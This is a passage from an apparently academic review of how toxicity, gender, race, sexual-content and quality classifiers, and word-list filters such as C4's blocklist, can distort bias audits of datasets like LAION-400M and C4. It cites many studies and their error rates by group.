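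Toxicity classifiers can also score languages differently, which is a problem for an audit that compares nationalities. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. An audit based on these scores would make Hindi pages look less toxic than they are and German pages more toxic.

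### Language models as annotators

Many auditors now write instructions for a general language model instead of training a classifier. They no longer need thousands of labelled tweets, but the model still has associations from its own training.

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection*, tested this approach for auditing training data. They combined twelve English datasets into 46,781 texts labelled for bias against nine kinds of group, such as those based on gender, race or religion. Given only instructions, four general models from 8 to 72 billion parameters wrongly labelled 53% to 77% of unbiased texts as biased. Giving them examples made them miss less bias but did not solve the problem of mislabelling unbiased texts. DeBERTa-v2-XL, a much smaller model that Majumdar and colleagues trained for the task, wrongly labelled 20%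 of unbiased texts and missed 7.5% of biased ones.

Errors also differed between kinds of group. When an 8-billion-parameter model was given only instructions, the share of biased texts it missed was about 60 percentage points higher for one kind of group than for another. Training small models with extra weight on rare categories usually narrowed this gap to 20 to 30 points, which is still large enough to distort a comparison.

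Most texts in the test were biased, unlike most web documents. If 1% of web documents were biased and DeBERTa's error rates stayed the same, only about 4% of the documents it flagged would be biased. The true figure would probably be higher, because the unbiased texts in this test were often hard cases, such as a complaint that people take every Black person for a criminal. But DeBERTa had trained on other texts from the same twelve datasets, so its lead over the general models may shrink on web pages.

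Speed is another reason to use small models. RoBERTa took 13 milliseconds per text, and the 70-billion-parameter model took at least 545. At those speeds, classifying one text for each document in C4 on the same equipment would take RoBERTa 55 days and the larger model more than six years. Auditors can use more machines, but the difference in speed explains why Udagawa and colleagues trained small models to imitate Mixtral.

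The models that Majumdar and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors that includes 421 templates with versions for seven groups, identical except for the group named. All four models had an overall balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences classified correctly) above 0.95.

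Two of them nevertheless missed more hate against women than against the other groups in otherwise identical sentences. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. In an audit, an 8.3-point difference would make hate against women look about 8% rarer than equally common hate against other groups. This distortion is modest compared with the doubled rates for African American English, but most of HateCheck's sentences are blunt, and the difference could be larger for subtler text.

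Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably close the gap. The definition also leaves out immigrants, and adding it raised Hy4's excess miss rate for them from 2.9 to 6.7 points. For some of these misses, the model's stated reason was that immigrants were not on the list. Naming some groups in the instructions may therefore change the comparison with every group left out.

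GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. Most of the remaining errors involved slurs that members of a group use among themselves, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. Wang and Song conclude that the disparity mostly reflects the make-up of the test. It still matters to an auditor, because real web text also contains more of these slurs for some groups than for others.

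Dialect also affects the labels that large language models assign. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same sentences in African American and standard American English. Eighteen rated the African American versions as more toxic, and all 19 rated them as angrier and less professional. This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons of tweets, because both versions had the same content and the dialect was known rather than inferred. Most models also rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less sociable, so a label for the attitude in a text may partly reflect the name of the person described.

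Taking the majority label from several models helps less than it seems, because the models tend to mislabel the same texts. Wang and Song also had their four models label about 4,880 film reviews as positive or negative. Half were originals and half were versions that people had edited to reverse the sentiment. Each model was right at least 91% of the time, but all four mislabeled the same 170 reviews. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been 0.14.

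People had edited nearly half of those reviews from negative to positive, and the models often pointed to leftover criticism or sarcasm, so some of the reference labels may be wrong. But if the models are wrong, an audit of sentiment would overstate hostility towards groups that people tend to praise ironically or with reservations, and a vote among the models would not reveal this error.

### Hosted classifiers and repeated audits

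A *hosted* classifier runs on a company's computers, and auditors send it text over the internet. Jigsaw's hosted classifier, Perspective, has not closed yet, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Auditors who don't already have access therefore cannot use Perspective to check earlier results.

Jigsaw's unannounced retraining also shifted labels mostly in one direction. Of the RealToxicityPrompts prompts whose label changed, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Hartmann and colleagues also report that rescoring changed the ranking of the 37 language models in a well-known toxicity benchmark. Retraining could likewise change an audit's comparison of two groups if it affected scores for one group's vocabulary more than the other's. For example, if the word "gay" no longer raised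 toxicity scores in a new version, an auditor who repeated the study would measure less toxicity around gay people even if the dataset hadn't changed.

Switching to another hosted service carries the same risk. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but Hartmann and colleagues note that users reach it through a single name that always points to the latest model. Language models hosted by a company can also change or disappear, and one of the four that Wang and Song tested is labelled a preview. Downloadable models avoid this risk. If a model takes a written definition of harmful content, the auditor also has to save the exact wording, because adding one definition changed Hy4's results for immigrants.

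If an audit saves the classifier's score for every document, later researchers can try a different threshold, compare other groups, or have people check a sample of the labels. But they need the classifier itself to test how it would score the same sentence about a different group or in a different dialect. Auditors who have relied on Perspective and still have access can run those tests only until the end of December.

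## Image labels: detecting people, gender, race and sexual content

An auditor can search text for words, but in a photograph one model has to find the people before another can label them. Each model's mistakes carry over into the next step. Girrbach and colleagues ran their copy of LAION-400M through a series of such models and described each step in unusual detail, so readers can see where errors might enter. In their comparison, they counted the captions directly but used models to infer everything about the people.

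### Finding the people

Girrbach and colleagues used YOLO11, an open model that draws a rectangle, or *bounding box*, around each object it recognises. It found 276.8 million people (an appendix to the same paper gives 267.4 million). They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. They chose this cut-off by shrinking 1,286 pictures of people with human gender labels and testing how often a vision-language model matched those labels. It matched 90% of the time at 30 pixels and less often at smaller sizes. The cut-off removes more than a quarter of the detected people, presumably including most of those in crowds and backgrounds.

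One person checked the boxes on 200 images. The boxes were correct in 82.5% of the images, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. Such errors distort a comparison between groups only if they affect some groups more than others. On Phase, a set of web photographs with human labels, the detector's sensitivity was between 82% and 83% for every gender and ethnic group, and slightly higher for men and for White people. On FACET, another human-labelled set, sensitivity was higher for women and for people with darker skin. These differences are small and go in opposite directions, so they are unlikely to explain a large association.

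### Labelling gender

InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B supplied the gender classifier's training labels. Each could label a box female, male, mixed (people of both genders) or unclear, and all three agreed on 73% of the three million boxes. Very few of the other 27% were in the training or test images, so the classifier's 97.2% test accuracy doesn't show how well it labeled similar boxes throughout LAION-400M.

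The model's accuracy was only 90% on FACET. Girrbach and colleagues suspect errors in that dataset's human labels because several other models' predictions also differed from the labels in 10–13% of cases, and some labels looked wrong when the researchers inspected them. Agreement among the models is weak evidence of labeling errors, since models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

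The classifier is a version of SigLIP, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP, that was fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task). Two people checked its labels on 648 images and found no case where it had confused a man with a woman. They disagreed with it only on images where it chose a gender and they chose "unclear" or "mixed". Sometimes the person was mostly hidden and the classifier relied on clothing, so its errors may depend on what else the picture shows.

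In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three other gender classifiers on 26,400 faces they had generated with two versions of Stable Diffusion. The classifiers mislabelled women more often than men, especially women generated from prompts with negative words such as "unhappy" or "untrustworthy". In a dataset audit, a classifier with this fault would count some unhappy-looking women as men and so overstate the association between men and unhappy captions. The reference label was the gender named in the prompt, so the image generator may have caused some of the apparent errors.

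### Labelling race

For race, Girrbach and colleagues used seven categories plus "unclear". To find training images, they searched the captions for country names and for words such as "Arab", "Latina" and "African American", and took a million boxes for each category. The same three models then labelled the boxes, and the researchers kept a box only if all three labels matched the category its caption had suggested. This kept 33.5% of the boxes in the Black category and 2.7% in the Latino category. The final set had 25,000 boxes per category.

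Pictures whose captions name a country or an ethnicity are an unusual selection. A photograph of a Mexican-American accountant at her desk probably has a caption about accounting rather than her ethnicity. Many photographs with "Iraq" in the caption come from war reporting. Each box includes clothing and a little background, so a classifier trained on these pictures could learn to treat a uniform or a headscarf as a sign that someone is Middle Eastern.

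Requiring the models to agree narrows the selection further, to people whose appearance best matches what the models learned for each category. The finished classifier was 87.4% accurate on validation images and 87.3% accurate on test images. Its F1 score for the Latino category was 0.91, among its highest, although people often disagree about who looks Latino. The score was probably this high because the test images had passed the same selection, which had removed 97% of the candidates.

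The classifier's average Cohen's kappa for race was 0.638 against the two human checkers, who agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.654. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that perceived race is substantially subjective and that the classifier is about as good as another person would be. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects 99% accuracy, but kappa measures how often two labellers disagree, regardless of which pictures they disagree about. If two people disagreed more or less at random while the classifier consistently labelled men in desert clothing as Middle Eastern, the kappas could be equal, but only the classifier's errors would create an association between the Middle Eastern label and war. The 648 images were also balanced by predicted gender and race without regard to their captions, so the check cannot show whether errors are more common when captions contain crime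 words.

More than half of all boxes were labelled "unclear". About 28% were labelled White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black. The unclear boxes matter if the classifier recognises some members of a group more easily than others. For example, it may recognise a Middle Eastern man in a keffiyeh but label one in a business suit "unclear", and the man in the keffiyeh is probably more likely to be in a news photograph. In the test images, Girrbach and colleagues found that "unclear" was a more common mistake for White people than for others. Across the whole dataset, however, the scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, which could mean that the classifier wrongly labels Black people "unclear" more often. Girrbach and colleagues prefer too many "unclear" labels to too many guesses.

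### Crime words

The +57% for men comes from images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words. Girrbach and colleagues dropped images where the gender or race was unclear or mixed, and also calculated the relative change for each racial group.

| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
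| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The word list includes words that can appear in captions unrelated to crime, such as "battery", which is also a phone part, and "assassin", which appears in the titles of games and films. Anyone can remove these words and count again. A caption also describes a whole picture rather than a particular person. The man in a photograph captioned "arrest" may be the police officer, so +57% does not mean that the dataset shows men mainly as criminals.

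Classifier errors may have changed the size of the association between men and crime words, but they are very unlikely to have created it. About 42% of boxes show men and 35% show women, so men are roughly 55% of those with a clear gender. If that is the baseline, an increase of 57% takes their share to about 86%. To produce this increase without a real association, the classifier would have to label about two thirds of the women in crime-captioned images as men. It never labelled a woman as a man in 648 checked images.

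The Middle Eastern figure is much less reliable because the group is small. Suppose it makes up 3% of people with a race label (an invented figure). A 206% increase would raise that to about 9%, and mislabelling 6 or 7% of everyone else in the crime-captioned images as Middle Eastern would have the same effect. A classifier that had learned race partly from war photographs could plausibly make that many mistakes, particularly as the human checkers also often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern. A real association still seems likely, since "terrorist" is on the word list and news photographs are common on the web, but its size is uncertain.

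Girrbach and colleagues repeated the analysis using only race labels above a confidence threshold, and their conclusions held. This makes it less likely that low-confidence labels explain the result. It does not rule out errors the classifier makes with high confidence, and a pattern learned from thousands of training pictures could well produce such errors. For comparison, one could directly count crime words in captions that contain "Iraqi", "Syrian" or "Arab". This count would not depend on a classifier, but it would miss every picture whose caption leaves out the person's origin.

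The audit's other findings use the same person labels, so they do not independently confirm the race labels. Among non-neutral captions, VADER rated 33% of those on images of men as negative, compared with 21% for women. The figure for Middle Eastern people was 40%, the highest of any racial group. But a hate speech classifier gave higher scores to captions on images of women. Its developers had trained it to detect hate against women and immigrants, and many of its high scores were for pornography. An auditor could therefore find worse captions for men or for women, depending on whether they measure sentiment or hate speech.

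In one analysis, both the group labels and the topics are inferred. A larger InternVL model wrote a description of each person, and Girrbach and colleagues measured which of 2,392 topics had the highest PMI with each group. Some matches are plainly wrong. "Curling" ranks second for Black women, probably because the descriptions mention curly hair, and "desserts" appears near "drought" for Middle Eastern men, presumably because of deserts. Girrbach and colleagues discarded "java (programming language)" for Southeast Asians because it referred to the island. These errors do little harm because nobody would believe them. "Assault" is also among the top topics for Black men, and readers are much more likely to believe that match. Most of the topics around it are contact sports, so it may come partly from descriptions of tackles.

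### From the dataset to the models

Girrbach and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce the gender associations in the data. They used two lists of words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images with that word in the caption that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing only women. They compared this share with the gender bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.

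CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, and a measure called cosine similarity indicates how closely an image matches a text. The bias for a word *c* is the average similarity between the word and images of women (*F*), minus the average for images of men (*M*), divided by the standard deviation over all the images:

$$d(c)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\mathrm{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\mathrm{sd}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

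A positive value means the model matches the word more closely with women. Girrbach and colleagues then fitted a straight line through 2,261 words from the longer list and calculated R², the share of the variation in the model's bias that the line explains. R² was 0.71 when the images of men and women came from LAION-400M, and 0.64 and 0.57 with images from two other sources. The correlation was weaker on the shorter list, which includes many adjectives that also describe things.

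For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 usable pictures per word from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted the women. R² was 0.64 for one version of the model and 0.63 for another.

InternVL3-2B labelled the gender of people in the Stable Diffusion pictures and was also one of the three models that labelled the training images for the LAION classifier, so the two sets of gender labels may share errors. If InternVL3-2B tends to label anyone in surgical scrubs as a man, the LAION classifier could learn the same tendency. "Surgeon" would then look male in both the dataset and the generated pictures, even if neither showed more men than women. Over many words, shared errors of this kind would raise R².

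The CLIP results suggest that this is not the main explanation. The two outside image sources were Phase, where people had labelled the gender, and a set of artificial faces. With both, R² fell from 0.71 but was still at least 0.57. Part of the drop may come from losing the shared labels, and part, as Girrbach and colleagues propose, from using pictures unlike those CLIP was trained on. Some overlap remains because SigLIP, which supplied the dataset's gender labels, resembles CLIP and may have learned similar stereotypes from other web images. There is no equivalent comparison for Stable Diffusion, but having people label the gender in a few thousand of the generated pictures would provide one.

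The correlation is also weaker evidence about causes than it may appear, because R² was about as high for the Stable Diffusion versions, which had trained on parts of LAION-5B, not LAION-400M. Most large collections of web images probably contain the same gender stereotypes, so a CLIP model trained on unrelated web data might correlate with LAION-400M too. Testing such a model would show how much of the correlation is specific to the training data.

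The result also does not extend to every association in the audit. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Nearly all of the 59 crime words leaned male in both the data and CLIP, but a word's bias in the data poorly predicted how strongly CLIP associated it with men.

### Older and newer tests of gender and race classifiers

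The best-known test of gender classifiers is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It found error rates in commercial systems of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, according to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025). A single overall accuracy figure would have hidden most of this gap. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the vendors then updated their systems and that a later audit found much smaller gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

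In 2019, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues described a problem with commercial gender classification that better training data could not fix. They tested commercial services on photographs of people who had stated their gender in a hashtag. According to *Fairness through Feedback*, the services recognised 95% to 100% of those who used "#woman", did consistently worse on transgender people, and could not classify nonbinary people at all.

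Newer systems do well on clear portraits. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that FairFace, a widely used open classifier, identified gender correctly 97% of the time and race about 90% of the time on the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. The race figure is for four categories merged from the classifier's original seven, so confusion within a merged category doesn't count as an error. Accuracy would probably be lower with all seven categories, and web photographs are harder to classify than portraits.

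Some recent general-purpose models do far worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) tested six models that fill in all the words of an answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. On FairFace's own labelled photographs, their accuracy for underrepresented racial groups was almost zero. Their gender errors favoured men in some model families and women in others. An auditor who labelled a dataset with one of these models might wrongly conclude that it contained almost no one from a particular racial group.

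Vision-language models can also add their own associations to the labels. Sony AI released FHIBE, a set of photographs for bias testing, in November 2025. Dataconomy's *Sony AI launches world's first ethical bias benchmark for AI images* (2025) reports that when models were asked what crime a pictured person might have committed, they gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". If an auditor used such a model to label both the person and the scene, they could mistake some of the model's associations for associations in the dataset.

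### Perceived and self-identified categories

Every label in Girrbach and colleagues' audit is a guess from appearance. FHIBE participants instead reported their own pronouns and ancestry (Sony AI, *Introducing FHIBE*), and could choose more than one ancestry (supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, 2025). The LAION classifier can assign only one category per person, so it would label someone with a Nigerian mother and a Korean father as Black, East Asian or "unclear".

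The right kind of label depends on the audit's question. Image models learn from what is visible, so perceived labels are right for studying whether a model associates crime with people who look Middle Eastern, even if a person in the training pictures was Greek. Perceived labels are unsuitable for finding out how many transgender people a dataset shows, or whether it depicts them fairly, because appearance does not establish whether someone is transgender. Girrbach and colleagues accept this limit and recommend that future image collections let people identify themselves. That is impossible for pictures already taken from the web, and Nature Asia notes that even FHIBE was difficult and expensive to create.

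Adding a "nonbinary" option does not solve the problem. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), InternVL2-8B had this option but applied it to only 332 of 5.7 million boxes around people in generated pictures, or about one in 17,000. That count reflects the appearances the model associates with being nonbinary, so it can't be used to estimate how many nonbinary people a set of photographs contains.

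Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, prohibits systems that use biometric data to infer certain traits of individuals, including race, religion and sexual orientation but not gender. It makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. An auditor who labels training images by perceived race to measure their balance therefore seems to be within the exception, provided the images are lawfully acquired. That condition may be hard to meet for photographs collected from the web without anyone's consent. EU data protection law separately restricts the processing of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin.

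The exception matters because the same Act gives some developers a reason to look for bias. According to Díaz and colleagues, Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they detect identifiable biases in their data. Girrbach and colleagues share their gender and race labels, and the classifiers, only on request because such labels are sensitive. Users must accept terms of use, and the researchers rule out surveillance, predictive policing and commercial profiling.

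### Sexual content

Díaz and colleagues tested whether LAION-400M associates queer people with sexual images. They searched the captions for six identity terms and ran a classifier for sexual content on the matching images. The share of images flagged differed widely between terms, and removing every flagged image could eliminate nearly half of the images for some terms. A topic classifier run on the captions also found differences between terms. The top three topics for "lesbian" were all pornographic, while those for "queer" were LGBT, event listings and online images.

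The image classifier was similar to the one in Google's Cloud Vision service. Without the classifier's error rates, a reader cannot tell how many flagged images were actually sexual. The captions make a strong association between "lesbian" and sexual content plausible. The comparison between terms is less certain, because such classifiers can score images of women and men differently.

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) measured how large the difference can be. The study tested three classifiers on two collections of photographs treated as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive. LAION released one of the classifiers alongside LAION-5B so that users could filter the data. Another compares each image with 17 undisclosed concepts, much as CLIP did to produce LAION-400M's own tags. The third is a conventional image classifier.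 The table gives the share of these photographs that each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Web photos, women | Web photos, men | Everyday photos, women | Everyday photos, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Comparison with 17 concepts | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Conventional classifier | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

On the web photographs, LAION's classifier flagged women 28 times as often as men. Part of that gap may reflect real differences between the pictures, since nobody had screened them individually and some were more revealing than others. This explanation is less likely to apply to the everyday photographs, where women were still more than six times as likely to be flagged. The same classifier made one mistake on 11,685 pictures without people.

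Leu and colleagues looked for the cause by covering parts of each picture and observing how the score changed. Women's faces affected the scores more than men's bare chests did. Many of the few men whom the classifiers flagged had a feminine or gender-nonconforming appearance. (The classifier that compares images with 17 concepts also flagged sausages and doughnuts.)

LAION's classifier also flagged web photographs of people with lighter skin more often than those of people with darker skin (8.4% versus 1.9%), and photographs of people aged 15 to 29 more often than those of older adults (12.3% versus 3.5%). These comparisons do not control for gender, so a larger share of women among the young or lighter-skinned people could explain some of the gap. Leu and colleagues chose not to download any sexual images, so the study does not report how many the classifier missed.

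Errors of this size could create much of a difference between the queer identity terms "lesbian" and "gay" in the share of images flagged as sexual. Suppose that 30% of the images for each term are sexual and the classifier recognises 90% of them. Suppose also that the "lesbian" images show only women, the "gay" images show only men, and the false positive rates are those of LAION's classifier on web photographs. The classifier would then flag 40% of the "lesbian" images and 27% of the "gay" images. A third of the flagged "lesbian" images would not be sexual. Díaz and colleagues used a different classifier, which may be more or less accurate.

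It is less clear whether these classifiers also over-flag queer people as such. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants who examined an image moderation scenario worried that such systems associate queerness with sexual deviancy. The flagged men in Leu and colleagues' study are consistent with that worry, but neither source measures an error rate for queer people.

An older audit's results mix a real problem in the dataset with a classifier's bias. *Large image datasets* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2020) used a classifier to score sexual content in every picture in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled images. The categories with the highest average scores contained mostly young women. The researchers checked the bikini category by eye and confirmed that 24 pictures were voyeuristic beach photographs. That finding doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy.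 The general link between young women and high scores comes at least partly from the classifier, because Leu and colleagues found that a classifier of the same kind gave harmless pictures higher scores when they showed women or young people.

Classifiers can miss sexual images too. LAION's tags mark less than 1% of LAION-400M as unsafe, but *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searches for ordinary words such as "Desi", "Nun" and "Latina" repeatedly returned explicit pictures, and calls the tags unreliable. If the tags miss such pictures more often for some search terms, an auditor who counts tags will underestimate how strongly the dataset sexualises the women those terms describe.

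All of these error rates depend on what counts as sexual. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) treats every artistic nude as safe, so each flagged painting is a false positive. A school choosing pictures for children might count the same flag as correct. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) adds that "not safe for work" is ambiguous and varies between cultures. Before comparing groups, an auditor needs to write down whether a swimsuit, a breastfeeding mother or a Renaissance nude belongs in the category, then check whether the classifier applies that rule equally to pictures of women and men.

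## Datasets already filtered by word lists and classifiers

Developers use classifiers and word lists to decide which pages and pictures to keep in a dataset, so a classifier can affect an audit even when the auditor only counts words. A count of the words near "lesbian" in C4 describes C4 correctly, but an auditor can't tell from it whether people on the web write about lesbians that way or whether a filter removed the pages that differed. To find out, the auditor has to run the same count on the data before and after filtering.

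### How filtering changes an association

Let *p* be the share of a group's documents that contain some content before filtering. If the filter keeps a proportion *k*₁ of those documents and *k*₀ of the group's other documents, the share afterwards is:

$$\text{share after filtering}=\frac{p\,k_1}{p\,k_1+(1-p)\,k_0}$$

Suppose that 20% of the pages mentioning gay men and 20% of those mentioning Catholics are about health. A word list that includes "sex" removes half of the health pages mentioning gay men and 10% of all other pages in both groups. Health then makes up 12% of the remaining pages mentioning gay men (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72)), but still 20% of those mentioning Catholics. An auditor who saw only the filtered data would wrongly conclude that web pages mentioning gay men are less often about health than those mentioning Catholics.

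If a filter removes the same fraction of a group's documents with and without a given type of content, the share of the group's documents containing that content does not change, however many documents the filter removes. Deleting a random half of the pages about gay men would make gay men less visible in the dataset without changing what they appear alongside. Most published comparisons give only one removal rate per group, which measures the loss of visibility. To measure a change in an association, an auditor needs separate removal rates for the group's documents with and without the content.

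### C4's blocklist

The list of obscene words used to filter C4 was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues host C4 with and without this filter, so anyone can compare the two versions. The filter removed 30 million of 395 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed documents were more than three times as long, on average, as those that remained, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

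The list includes "sex", so C4 should contain almost no pages with that word. An auditor who counted how often "sex" appears near "lesbian" in C4 would get a number close to zero, which would be correct for C4 but would not show how often the two words appear together on the web.

Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in mainly sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with removal than words for races and ethnicities. In a small sample of removed documents that the researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, and several of these were about same-sex relationships.

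The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned these labels, and its errors may be related to which documents the blocklist removes. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) found in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that "ass" was among the five blocklist words that matched most often in newer Common Crawl text. The word is also a marker of African American English, so a page that contains it is more likely to get that label and is certain to be removed. The 42% figure may therefore be too high. The model labelled only 0.07% of the documents left in C4 as African American English.

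### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared word lists with classifiers by running seven filters on five samples of an August 2024 crawl. Each sample contained about 103,000 English documents. They used Wikidata to look up the gender and origin of each person named in the text. The study's "post-colonial" category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table gives the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

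| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
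| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

A word list can disadvantage a group as much as a classifier does. C4's blocklist removed mentions of Western women at a rate 1.9 percentage points higher than mentions of Western men, while the largest gap for a toxicity classifier was 0.7 points. Profanity-check was more skewed in relative terms, removing mentions of women at four times the rate of mentions of men. Perspective showed essentially no difference, and its figure for post-colonial women represents about six mentions per sample.

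Errors in a word list are at least easy to see. For example, the Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "married to", which is presumably a fragment of a longer insult and would flag many harmless sentences in biographies.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but the effect on the totals is small. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's blocklist. The OpenWebText quality classifier, which removed far more text, raised their share to 24.7%. The blocklist's effect on C4 itself was probably larger, because C4's developers deleted whole pages while this test removed only sentences.

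The blocklist and toxicity classifiers also weakened the association between women and pornography, an effect many developers would want. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. For men, the removed occupations were similar to those in the original text. An auditor who examined only the filtered data would underestimate how strong the association was in the crawl.

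The results cover only people with a Wikidata entry, and two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. Actors and singers were more prominent among the women than among the Western men, who were more often writers or politicians. This difference could explain part of the gap, because articles about films are more likely to contain a word such as "nude" than articles about parliament. The removal rates for women who are not famous could be quite different. Matching by name can also confuse a private individual with a celebrity of the same name.

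### Quality classifiers

A *quality classifier* scores how closely a page resembles reference text that a developer considers good. Developers train it to distinguish the reference text from random web pages, then drop or thin out the low-scoring pages. The reference texts in the table were Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. It identified the site creators' occupations and locations from what they wrote about themselves. Models extracted these labels, so some are wrong. The country labels were 91% accurate in a check of 200 pages.

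The quality classifiers acted largely as topic filters. When Lucy and colleagues kept the top-scoring 10% of pages under a classifier trained on OpenWebText, 43% of game developers' pages remained. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, home inspectors lost 31% of their pages. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak. Most of the filters favoured individuals, although the researchers had expected them to favour the polished writing of organisations.

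A filter that selects pages only by topic can still change a measured association, because it changes the baseline. Suppose men make up 80% of the people on software pages and 50% on all other pages, and that software pages are 10% of the dataset. The baseline is 53%, and the relative change for men on software pages is +51%. If a quality filter keeps software pages at three times the rate of other pages, they become 25% of the dataset. The baseline rises to 57.5% and the relative change falls to +39%, although men still make up 80% of the people on software pages.

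Language filters disadvantage some regions. Lucy and colleagues found that CLD2, a widely used language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe, even though they had selected only pages that another detector classified as probably English. Some of these pages were partly in another language, and others contained foreign names that the detector misclassified. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language detectors after they controlled for topic and length. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its gross domestic product.

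Newer filters often rely on a language model to judge quality. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes developers giving a model a written definition of quality and asking it to score each page. The scores then depend on the definition and the model rather than on a reference collection.

Quality filtering does not reliably remove toxic text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering. To an auditor, the filtered dataset would look more toxic than an unfiltered one.

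### CLIP scores for images and captions

Filtering image-text datasets by CLIP score, as was done for LAION-400M, can directly create an association. Suppose two equally good photographs have the caption "a doctor at work", and CLIP scores the one of a man at 0.31 and the one of a woman at 0.29. With LAION-400M's threshold of 0.3, only the photograph of the man remains. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites work by Birhane and others showing that CLIP tends to favour image-text pairs that match gender stereotypes.

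In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured what such a filter removes. They used CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions that its creators released before applying CLIP. From a version with 12.8 million pairs, they kept the 30% with the highest scores, as CommonPool's creators had done, and calculated the *pass rate*, the share of pairs kept, for different groups.

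Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions with other identity terms. The researchers found the terms by matching words, so this comparison needs no model besides the filter. They discarded "black" and "white" because these words mostly described clothes.

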